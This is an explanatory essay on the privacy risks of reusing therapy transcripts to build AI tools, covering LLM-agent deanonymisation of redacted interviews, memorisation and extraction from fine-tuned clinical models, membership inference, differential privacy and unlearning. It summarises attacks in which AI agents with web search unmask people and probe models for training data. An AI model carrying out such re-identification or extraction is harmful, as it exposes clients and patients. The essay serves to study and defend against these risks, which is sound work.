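Long before language models, researchers knew that redacted records could be traced to individuals. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together could single out 87% of Americans. She also found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by linking it to public records. Her work influenced the Safe Harbor list, which is why it requires companies to remove full birth dates and most postcodes.

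A later study, cited by Palacios and colleagues, is closer to the nurse's case. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to Washington State hospital records that listed no names or addresses. Someone could use the newspaper coverage of the bakery fire to identify the nurse in the same way.

Language models made it practical to try re-identifying people from redacted free text. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match redacted notes about heart-failure patients in New York to a database of several thousand people. After the best of three redaction tools had masked everything it detected, the model still matched 9% of notes to the right patient. But the researchers had chosen notes with many identifying details. When they took the first note for each patient instead, an early version of the model matched only 5%.

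*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone. After standard software had redacted the notes, the researchers trained a small language model to predict six facts: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the month and year of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The researchers then looked for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

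At best, the model found the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 290 attempts. This was about 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact, which succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000 attempts.

This result may overstate the risk, because the researchers assumed that the attacker had a complete database of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have. It may also understate the risk, because their attacker used only six broad facts and never looked anything up. Someone who had read about the bakery fire might recognize the nurse without having to guess the nurse's insurance. The researchers also point out that a small rate can affect many people. In a widely used public collection of hospital records, 0.34% would be about 170 patients.

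One study tested how well a model could predict a patient's borough. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the redacted note and 82.8 from the original. Redaction removed little of the information about where people lived, because illness, work and hobbies vary between neighbourhoods. A company can't remove all such clues without also removing the details that make the note useful.

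### Interviews that anyone could download

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The interviews resemble therapy sessions in that a sympathetic interviewer asks follow-up questions and people gradually reveal more.

Within weeks, Li had used language models with web search to trace some of the participants (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li linked six of those to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

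Six is 25% of the 24, but less than 5% of all the scientists. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because a scientist who describes a project to an interviewer has often described it in a public paper under her own name. Most therapy clients have published nothing about the subject of their sessions.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A therapist could hardly give clients the same advice, because they would have little to discuss if they left out everything identifying.

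Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a different system in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and identified nine of 33 scientists, though they could check the matches only by hand. They had firmer evidence from Hacker News, a technology forum. They took 338 users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked the system who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for one to four dollars per person. The researchers acknowledge that these users were much easier to identify than most, since anyone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide.

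In other experiments, Lermen and colleagues tried to match accounts, or parts of accounts, that belonged to the same person, including two periods of one Reddit user's history. In the best of three such tests, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. SimplePractice separates transcripts from clients' accounts, but if the nurse talks about the bakery in ten sessions, someone with the whole pool of transcripts could probably link those ten in a similar way, and each would add details to the others.

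The most representative figure comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so the true number could be higher and some matches could be wrong.

To get around this, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their lives on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best models correctly identified 47–48% of these people. When the six strongest search-enabled systems marked a name as high-confidence, it was correct 89–97% of the time. An attacker could therefore discard the other names and keep a short, fairly reliable list.

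Masking names and places did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to trace, at least one model still identified 85% of the people after masking. The sample was deliberately made up of people who were easy to identify, but the result suggests that names are not the main thing that identifies someone with a detailed public profile.

AI companies can tell their models to refuse such requests. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, correct identifications in the sample fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. In addition, two of the five best configurations used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's supervision. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) adds that safeguards against linking records can make AI agents worse at legitimate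 tasks.

### Why a life story is harder to hide than a list of facts

A company can delete or blur individual columns in a hospital database, but a psychiatric history is a sequence of events in which the order and the causes matter. The nurse's sleep got worse after the fire and again after the overdose, and she feels guilty because she was at work both times. A clinician needs that sequence to understand her, but her brother would recognise it even with every name removed.

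In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) took 90 case histories from a book of psychiatric cases written by clinicians and measured how similar in meaning each was to its redacted version, with identical texts scoring 1. Masking names and other identifiers left an average similarity of 0.90, so most of the story remained. When a language model rewrote the whole case, similarity fell to 0.80.

Their own method first turns the case into a diagram of symptoms, treatments and events, with the timing and causes marked. Software then changes the patient's background and circumstances but keeps the clinical structure, and a language model writes a new story from the altered diagram. In the nurse's case, the fire might become a flood at her uncle's hardware shop. Similarity fell to 0.72.

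Five psychiatrists then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily someone could connect rewritten versions of ten cases with the original patient. Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.5, compared with 2.8 for a language model's ordinary rewrites. No Anonpsy version was rated above 3. One case got a 3 from two raters because it mentioned Lyme disease, which was rare enough for clinicians to remember the patient by. Lim and Kim warn that patients with rare diagnoses or very distinctive symptoms may remain recognisable.

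These ratings are impressions of risk, since nobody tried to identify a real patient. The cases were also tidy summaries written for teaching. A session transcript is many times longer, and the client and therapist keep returning to the same events. If the software turned the bakery into a hardware shop, it would also have to change the flour on her father's hands and the therapist's remark about it 20 minutes later. Lim and Kim left out a couple's case because their method assumes one patient per record, so the method does not yet cover couples or groups.

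Redaction also does little against people who already know something about the client. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker three facts about a patient and tested how much more it could learn from a collection of redacted records. In one example, the attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, lost her job three months ago and sleeps late. It can use these facts to find a redacted record that mentions a weekly social gathering, low mood and a new marijuana habit. After Azure's commercial tool had redacted the records, 74% of the original information was still available to such an attacker.

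That doesn't mean the attacker identified 74% of the patients, and the records came from medical exam questions, not real people's files. But the experiment resembles the threat the nurse might fear most. Her supervisor already knows about the night shifts and the fire. If he found her transcript, he could recognize her from those details and read what she had said about him.

### What rewriting costs

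Rewriting a transcript can work well at keeping strangers from identifying the speaker. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they had traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. After Presidio had redacted the interviews, three AI models could still trace between 26 and 40 of them. A rewriting method from earlier research reduced this to between 10 and 12.

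Their new method, AURA, first searches the web for details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those details, replaces them with less specific ones, and checks how much useful content is left. After AURA rewrote the interviews, the three models traced between zero and seven of them. The rewritten versions kept about 72–76% of the information that the researchers thought an analyst would want.

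So a company could protect people far better than Presidio does and keep about three-quarters of the content. Whether the missing quarter matters depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether software confuses "I" with "my brother" doesn't need the detail about the bakery. But in therapy, small changes can alter what a symptom means. If a rewrite gives the nurse a day job, her insomnia looks like a sign of depression instead of a result of working nights.

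Lim and Kim found errors of this kind when a language model rewrote cases freely. A patient's belief that others were persecuting him could become a belief in his own greatness, which might suggest a different illness. They also had GPT-5 diagnose each version and scored its agreement with the published diagnoses, with 1 meaning full agreement. The originals scored 0.67, the masked versions 0.62, Anonpsy's versions 0.57 and the free rewrites 0.55. Psychiatrists who diagnosed ten of the cases did about equally well with Anonpsy's versions and the originals, but ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

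Researchers seldom measure how much clinical information is lost in redaction. Aghakasiri and colleagues reviewed work on redaction by language models and found only one earlier study that had tried to measure this loss, by checking whether a redacted note still led to the same diagnosis codes. They object that a patient's family situation or job can affect her treatment without changing any code. In therapy those facts are often the main subject, so a transcript could pass the check even after losing most of its value.

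A company could also train a model on real records and use it to generate artificial ones. Xin and colleagues found that 48% of the original information was still available from such records. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result, gave the strongest protection of the methods they tested, but the notes it produced were worse than no notes at all for answering medical exam questions. Better methods may reduce this loss of usefulness, but limiting what any one person contributes will always make it hard to preserve a rare story like the one that identifies the nurse.

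### Voices

In audio recordings, the voice can also identify a speaker, whatever she says. HIPAA lists voiceprints as identifiers. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert et al., 2024) tested how well software could match unnamed recordings to known speakers, using celebrity interviews and recordings of 941 people from the Mayo Clinic. On the celebrity recordings, the software made two false matches for every 100 correct ones when it had 100,000 comparisons to make, and 141 for every 100 when it had six million.

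They concluded that the risk was high in a small pool of speakers but low in practice, because an attacker with a large pool couldn't tell the true matches from the false ones. That offers some reassurance about strangers, but less in a small town, where anyone who works with the nurse would know her voice. SimplePractice deletes the audio once it has a transcript, which removes this risk, though not any risk from keeping the text.

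### Strangers, neighbours and time

No published study appears to have tested whether clients can be re-identified from real therapy transcripts. The nearest evidence comes from hospital notes, work interviews, teaching cases and artificial conversations, and it isn't clear whether therapy clients are easier or harder to identify than the people in those tests. Most clients leave fewer public traces of what they discuss than scientists leave of their research. But clients talk for hours about their families, jobs and worst experiences, while Anthropic's interview participants mostly talked about software.

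For a stranger trying to identify clients in bulk, 0.34% and 3.4% are probably better guides than the 67% from Hacker News, though neither figure comes from therapy data. The stranger would also have to obtain the transcripts first. Most clients would therefore probably stay unknown to most strangers after good redaction. People whose lives have made the news are an exception, and the nurse may be one of them.

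Even if a company removes every identifier on the list, a colleague who recognises the bakery fire can still identify the nurse. AURA's results don't address the threat from people who know the client, because its attackers relied on the web. Only removing or changing the story would help, so a full transcript that keeps it is not anonymous in the ordinary sense of the word.

Errors can hurt other people too. Lermen and colleagues' system gave 25 wrong names. If someone traced the nurse's transcript to the wrong night nurse, that woman might have to answer for an accusation about her supervisor that she never made. She couldn't prove her innocence without knowing whose transcript it was.

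A redacted transcript that nobody can trace when a company stores it may also become easy to trace later, as related information is published. Li notes that some scientists who couldn't be traced had described papers still under review, and each will become easier to find when the paper appears. Similarly, the nurse's brother might give an interview about his recovery five years from now, or the local newspaper might put its archive online. Attackers' tools will probably improve as well.

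Companies can reasonably reply that defenders' tools are improving too. A company that still holds its transcripts could test them against new attacks every year, redact them again and delete any that it could no longer protect. But it can't do that with a copy that somebody has already stolen or bought.

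## What a trained model retains of its training sessions

A company that trains a model on the nurse's sessions may create another, partial copy of them that nobody can open and redact. Even if the company deleted every transcript it holds, its chatbot could still sometimes repeat one of her sentences. The likelihood depends on how the company trained the model and on what the person questioning it already knows.

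### How a passage ends up in the parameters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, software runs a passage through the model, checks the probability the model gave each actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. Memorisation occurs when the model retains particular examples as well as the patterns they share.

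Small adjustments compound over a passage. Suppose the nurse's description of the bakery fire is 30 tokens long, and the model gives each correct next token a 50% chance. If someone typed the words leading up to the description, the model would reproduce it with probability 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If training raises each token's chance to 95%, the probability becomes 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

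Much of what she says, such as "I can't sleep", occurs in thousands of other sessions, so a model can predict it without retaining anything about her. But an overdose nine days after a bakery fire occurs only in hers, and a model can hardly get better at predicting it without storing some of it. The 2023 survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* describes the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's theoretical result that a model may have to memorise some examples to be as accurate as possible when its data contains many rare kinds of case. Engineers therefore can't treat all memorisation as a fault to fix. Mandal and colleagues add that mental health datasets are often small and contain a larger share of rare cases.

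Repetition also raises the risk. Clinicians often copy text from one medical note into the next, so the same details about a patient may appear many times in a model's training data. Nobody copies transcripts forward, but the nurse may talk about the fire every week, and engineers usually train a model on the same data several times. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), text used very late in fine-tuning can leave a stronger trace than text used more often but earlier.

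### Extraction and membership inference

Someone attempting extraction tries to get the model to produce text or facts he doesn't already have. The nurse's supervisor might type the beginning of a story about a bakery fire into the chatbot and see what it adds. A company could block any output that matches a training transcript word for word, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that models can produce slightly altered versions of memorised text, which this filter would miss.

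In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether the company trained on it. The attacker usually measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for text from its training. Success with a hospital model might reveal only that someone was once a patient there, but if a company trained its model entirely on therapy sessions, success would reveal that the nurse was in therapy. However, the attacker would need something close to her own words, and usually also the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't display.

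*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that an average membership score can hide leakage concentrated in a few records. A company that reported only the average could therefore miss that its model repeats one client's story.

### What tests on clinical models found

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) reported an early, reassuring test in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* They inserted invented names into notes about 27,906 hospital patients and trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on the notes. When given a name and asked which conditions the patient had, the model did worse than guessing the most common conditions for everyone. They warned that larger models, and models that generate text, might leak more. Today's chatbots and documentation tools use larger models that generate text, so the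 result is weak evidence about them.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned large language models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut health system. They left identifiers in the records to measure what the models would reproduce. When they gave a fine-tuned model the first 500 tokens of a record, 28–31% of its outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original, compared with 7–9% before fine-tuning. With only the first 50 tokens, the figure was 2–5%. Across 10,000 outputs, one model reproduced 3,192 identifiers, mostly dates, ages and names.

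The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source records and found 98 sensitive details that are not usually counted as identifiers, including substance use and a patient's despair after her father's death. Removing names before training would have left most of these in. Stopping training earlier might not have helped much either, because memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

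Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* that what an attacker already knew about a patient greatly affected how much their model revealed. They trained the model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices, each with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Given only what an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and marital status, the model revealed diagnoses no better than chance. Given the contents of an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of last visit, clinician and practice), it reproduced text from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 at revealing which patients had had an abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

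The 95.9% figure overstates the harm, because 36% of the matching tokens were template text such as section headings. A model trained on redacted transcripts also couldn't link the nurse's name to her story. But her supervisor doesn't need her name, because he knows about the night shifts and the fire and might be able to use those details the way the researchers used the appointment details.

Models trained on coded records, which contain diagnoses and test results but no free text, have leaked much less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, found that basic demographic details never led such a model to predict a sensitive diagnosis confidently enough for them to flag it. Longer extracts from a record did, but a model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised it. When the model predicted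 HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, it made an inference that a doctor might make. The researchers had more reason to worry when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old, given little more than a history of falls. To test for memorisation, they suggest changing a personal detail such as the patient's age. If the prediction disappears, the model may have memorised that individual.

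Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, ruled out inference altogether by training a model on the coded records of 228,508 patients, each given a random label, A or B. Nothing in a patient's history could predict the label, so a model that recovered it must have memorised it. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000. They also gave a model trained without the labels short extracts that each matched only one patient. It mentioned depression no more often for depressed patients in its training data than for depressed patients outside it.

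Membership inference has had mixed success. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a medical question-answering model on 10,000 items from its training data and 10,000 others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they identified 1.46% of the training items, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing. At the same rate, the attacks listed in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) identified under 5% of one healthcare dataset but up to 41% of a set of medical instructions.

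None of these researchers tested a model trained on therapy sessions. A model fine-tuned for many passes on a few thousand sessions is probably closer to the overtrained model than to the one trained on data from 228,508 patients. A model trained in a single pass on millions of sessions would be much safer on average, though perhaps not for a client with a story like the nurse's.

### Exposure under the four kinds of reuse

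Quality checks and prompt revision avoid these risks because they do not change the model's parameters, but a person or another model still has to read the transcripts.

| Use | Who or what handles the transcript | What the product may retain | What deleting the transcript achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality checks | Employees or a checking model | Nothing | Removes the text |
| Prompt revision | Employees or a model that suggests changes | Any example that someone pastes into the prompt | Removes the text, if someone also deletes the example |
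| Fine-tuning a note-writing tool | Training software, and perhaps reviewers | Passages or details, which might appear in another client's draft note | Leaves the trained model as it was |
| Building a chatbot | Any of the above, depending on the method | The same if the company fine-tunes, but now strangers can question the model | Leaves any trained model as it was |

A company that only revises prompts can therefore truthfully say that its model has memorised nothing, while holding a large store of transcripts that someone could steal or a court could demand. Mireshghallah and Li argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) that researchers have neglected privacy risks other than memorisation. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they reviewed, 48% dealt with leaks of training data. They think the risk of verbatim leaks from a model's original training on web text is overrated,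 but that memorisation during fine-tuning is a real risk.

Some of their examples involve no memorisation. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database at the AI company DeepSeek with over a million lines of logs, including users' chats. People who pressed a "share" button in the chatbot Grok unknowingly made more than 370,000 conversations searchable on the web. The stored transcript is probably the greater danger for the nurse, because a thief who gets it has the whole session, while someone questioning a model may get a sentence and can't be sure it is real.

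*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that people can also keep a secret without forgetting it, because they judge whom to tell. The nurse's therapist, for example, still remembers the affair. Nobody can yet rely on a chatbot to judge correctly every time, so engineers try to limit what it retains.

### Differential privacy

A short formula defines the limit that differential privacy puts on one record's influence. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training procedure A that involves some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

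Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality has to hold with the datasets in either order. If ε (epsilon) is small, the company would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without the record. The software caps how far each example can move the parameters, then adds random noise to the adjustments. Most methods also allow a small probability, δ (delta), that the limit set by ε fails.

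The limit loosens quickly as ε rises. The table also shows how far studying the model could raise someone's estimate that the company used a record, if that estimate starts at 50%. The last column uses a theorem from *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024). The paper defines memorisation of an example as the increase in the model's chance of getting it right when it is in the training data, and proves that this increase can't exceed 1 − e^−ε.

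| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Highest justified estimate, starting from 50% | Most that training on an example can add to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 10 percentage points |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 63 percentage points |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97 percentage points |
| 40 | About 2 × 10¹⁷ | Almost 100% | Almost 100 percentage points |

These are upper bounds, and actual leakage is often far lower. Yue and colleagues planted invented secrets in a training set of Yelp reviews, repeating some of them 100 times. An ordinary model reproduced four of the five secrets, while a model trained with ε set to 4 reproduced none. A company could fairly cite such results to defend a loose setting, but it would then be relying on the experiment rather than the mathematical guarantee.

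A company also has to say what counts as one record. If it protects each session at ε = 1 and the nurse has 40 sessions, comparing the model with one that never used her data means applying the inequality 40 times. Her own bound is then only ε = 40, which guarantees her practically nothing. To give her ε = 1 for all her therapy, the company would have to cap her total contribution and add more noise to mask it. It would also need to know which sessions came from the same client, but SimplePractice deliberately removes that information before it pools transcripts.

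### What the noise costs

In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) used 1,304 clinical notes to measure how much usefulness models lose under differential privacy. They fine-tuned three models and had each write artificial notes from lists of key phrases. Notes from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, included 24.1% of the requested phrases without differential privacy and 5.3% with it at ε = 1. The other two, newer Llama models, lost nothing by this measure (the better one went from 19.2% to 21.9%), perhaps because they could already write a plausible note before fine-tuning. They didn't ask clinicians to judge the quality of the notes.

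Another approach adds noise to the words before the text is shared. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried this on 102 intensive-care notes, then trained software on the altered text to recognise drugs and disorders. The software performed poorly at ε = 32 or below. At the strictest settings, fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder survived, too few to train a second tool meant to detect side effects. Results improved when a language model removed identifiers before the noise was added. These ε values aren't comparable with those for training, because this method applies the noise word by word.

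The noise might do more harm in therapy than either test suggests, because it obscures rare stories, which may matter most for training a note-writing tool.

### Synthetic transcripts

If a company trains its chatbot on artificial sessions written by another model, the chatbot doesn't train on the nurse's transcript directly. But the other model trained on real sessions, and its output can include details from them, as Xin and colleagues found with artificial medical records.

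Sarkar and colleagues found that even at ε = 1, the better Llama model wrote artificial notes that repeated identifiers from 27 of the 1,304 real notes, nearly as many as the 29 without differential privacy. Differential privacy helped GPT-2 more, reducing the number from 49 to 15. These repeats are consistent with the guarantee, which limits the influence of one note but doesn't forbid any particular word, so a hospital's name or a date that occurs in many notes can easily reappear. The researchers also made a match more likely by prompting the models with phrases from the real notes, after removing the identifiers.

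Artificial text can reveal something even when it copies nothing. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a test for this: plant invented examples in the original data, train a second model only on the artificial text, and see whether the second model shows traces of them. A company that calls its synthetic sessions private should be able to show the results of such a test. If it can't, clients have little reason to assume that artificial transcripts are safer than well-redacted real ones. (Researchers can also write dialogues without using any client's session, which avoids the problem.)

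### Federated training

In federated training, each clinic keeps its transcripts and trains a copy of the model on its own computers. It sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which averages them with the changes from other clinics. No company then holds a pool of everyone's sessions that could be stolen.

The changes can still reveal training data. In 2019, researchers at MIT reconstructed images and text from the changes that computers share in this kind of training. Encryption can hide each clinic's contribution so that the server receives only the total, but the finished model may memorise the nurse's story just as it would without encryption. A clinic would also need differential privacy to limit that.

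Federated training suits a group of hospitals better than a company that makes a documentation tool. The company already receives each transcript to draft the note, and a therapist in solo practice doesn't have the computers to train a language model. Mireshghallah and Li also object that decentralised methods, which researchers have put much effort into, don't address uninformed consent.

### Can a model unlearn a session?

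Training a model on other data doesn't reliably erase what it memorised. Li, Qian and colleagues compared the passages that a medical model could reproduce before and after further fine-tuning. Both versions could reproduce between 50% and 87% of all the memorised passages, depending on the dataset and the length of the prompt. The passages came from public guidelines and research abstracts, but nothing suggests that a model would lose a client's words faster.

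Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. Some methods adjust the parameters to make the unwanted text less likely. These methods need little computation, but they may hide the text instead of removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them and found that the models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

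The dependable way to remove a session from a model is to retrain without it, and a company can plan ahead to make this cheaper. It could divide its clients into 20 groups, train a separate component on each, and retrain only the nurse's component when she withdraws. Or it could freeze the original model and train a small add-on, as Sarkar and colleagues did. Their Llama add-ons each took about 90 minutes to train on one high-end chip, though a commercial training set would take much longer. Discarding the add-on restores the original model exactly as it was before training on any sessions. If a company says it can't afford to retrain, the expense may result from how it chose to build the model.

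### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and had misled users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from information that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

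Such an order prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it shouldn't have used. The nurse can't demand one herself because the FTC has to bring the case. The FTC would probably have nothing to allege if the company had disclosed the reuse and she later changed her mind. Most of these orders came from settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's power extends.

### What a company can promise a client who withdraws

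If the nurse withdraws before any training, a company that has kept a protected link to her transcripts can delete them and truthfully tell her so. It should name any exceptions, such as backups. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google keeps some staff-reviewed chats for up to three years after users delete them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, and the order applied for several months. A company that has removed the link to her transcripts can promise only to exclude her future sessions.

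Telling a client "we have deleted your data" is misleading if a model trained on her sessions is still running. The company could honestly promise to build the next version from a model that was never trained on them, to leave out any synthetic transcripts the old model wrote, and to switch the old model off by a stated date. If it had strictly limited each client's influence on the model during training, it could add that her sessions made little difference to it. It can't promise that employees who read her sessions will forget what they read, or recover a copy that someone else has taken.

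Suppose she withdraws consent in March and the company retrains the chatbot every three months. By July she could know that the version in use was not trained on her sessions. Until then, her supervisor could still question the old version, which was trained on them.

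## Do mental health chatbots need real therapy sessions?

A company could avoid most of these problems by never training on clients' sessions, but it might end up with a worse chatbot. People who believe that clinical records should serve future patients assume that training on real sessions produces better tools. If a chatbot trained on other material works equally well, a company has little reason to ask the nurse for her sessions.

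### What a session can teach

Some of what happens in therapy is hard to invent. For example, the therapist might say the nurse must be angry with her brother. The nurse says "not really" and starts talking about the bakery. The therapist lets it go, and two weeks later asks where she was when she heard about the overdose. The nurse then says for the first time that she was at work and feels guilty about it. A model trained on the whole treatment might learn that a short answer can mean the therapist guessed wrong, and that finding out why can take weeks. Someone writing an example dialogue in an afternoon would probably have the nurse correct the therapist straight away.

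Transcripts leave out other parts of a session. A transcript may not show that the nurse was silent for ten seconds before she changed the subject, and a text chatbot can't tell whether a silent user is thinking or doing something else. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience, told Valley News (2026) that an app responds only to language, while he has learned to read how a client acts.

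A model can also learn the wrong things from real sessions. Therapists make mistakes, and transcripts don't mark them. The clients are people who could get therapy, so a model learns less about those who couldn't. Some methods may depend on a relationship with a human therapist. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, argue that the alliance between therapist and client requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. If they are right, a model trained on sessions will copy techniques that work only when a person uses them.

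### How Dartmouth built Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College have tried three kinds of training material for Therabot, a chatbot they began developing in 2019. They started with posts from online peer-support forums. When a researcher told the chatbot he was depressed, it replied that it didn't want to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

Next they used transcripts of videos that teach psychotherapy. This version replied with "mm-hm" and "go on", and within about five exchanges it blamed the user's problems on a parent. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, told the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) that only about one reply in ten was both acceptable and personal. "Mm-hm" can encourage a client who sees her therapist nodding, but it is nearly useless as text on a phone.

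The team then wrote its own dialogues, in which a patient describes a problem and the chatbot responds with methods that have worked in clinical trials. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on them, and a second expert reviewed each dialogue before it went into the training data. The writing took three years, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). By about mid-2022, nine in ten replies met the team's standard. Jacobson called the others "weird" and lacking in "human-ness", according to The Daily Beast's *The strange nervous rise of the therapist chatbot*.

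Jacobson says the earlier versions did poorly because they imitated the wrong data. That is probably a large part of the reason, but the comparison wasn't controlled, and language models in general improved a lot between 2019 and 2022. Teaching videos also differ from ordinary sessions. The second version's failure shows that training on therapists' words alone can produce a poor chatbot, but a company that carefully selected and annotated real sessions might do better.

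It is also unclear how much Therabot learned from the clinicians' dialogues. Heinz told Valley News that the team trained its own model from scratch, but Moore and colleagues describe Therabot as a fine-tuned language model. If it was fine-tuned, the original model had already been trained on an enormous amount of other text and learned from it how people talk about distress, and the dialogues mainly taught it how to respond.

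### Therabot's trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, report the first randomised trial of a chatbot of this kind, Therabot. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and could keep using it for another four. The rest went on a waiting list.

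Therabot users improved significantly more than the waiting group in all three conditions. Their symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, which Jacobson compares to eight therapy sessions.

A waiting list is easy to outperform. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have produced a similar effect. Jacobson replied that comparing Therabot with a waiting list was reasonable because most people with these conditions get no treatment. That comparison can show whether Therabot is better than nothing, but not what made it work.

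Moore and colleagues add that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians reviewed all of Therabot's messages. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most companion systems don't have.

Even so, Heinz's team built Therabot, a chatbot that probably helps people, without training it on any client's private sessions. Heinz told Valley News that the team has also never trained Therabot on conversations from its studies, because that would require every participant's consent and because removing names isn't enough to hide who someone is. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies.

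### Ash and Tee

Slingshot says on its website only that Ash learned from "expert data". In the company's own study, *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that Ash's training data included more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts. They say the material came, with permission, from people receiving care around the United States, but they don't explain what those people agreed to. So Ash, like Talkspace's Tee, appears to have learned from real care. Clinicians then annotated examples for fine-tuning.

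The study followed 305 adults who used Ash in 2025. Their average score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell from 15.5 to 10.8 in six weeks. Anxiety also fell, and users reported less loneliness and more contact with other people.

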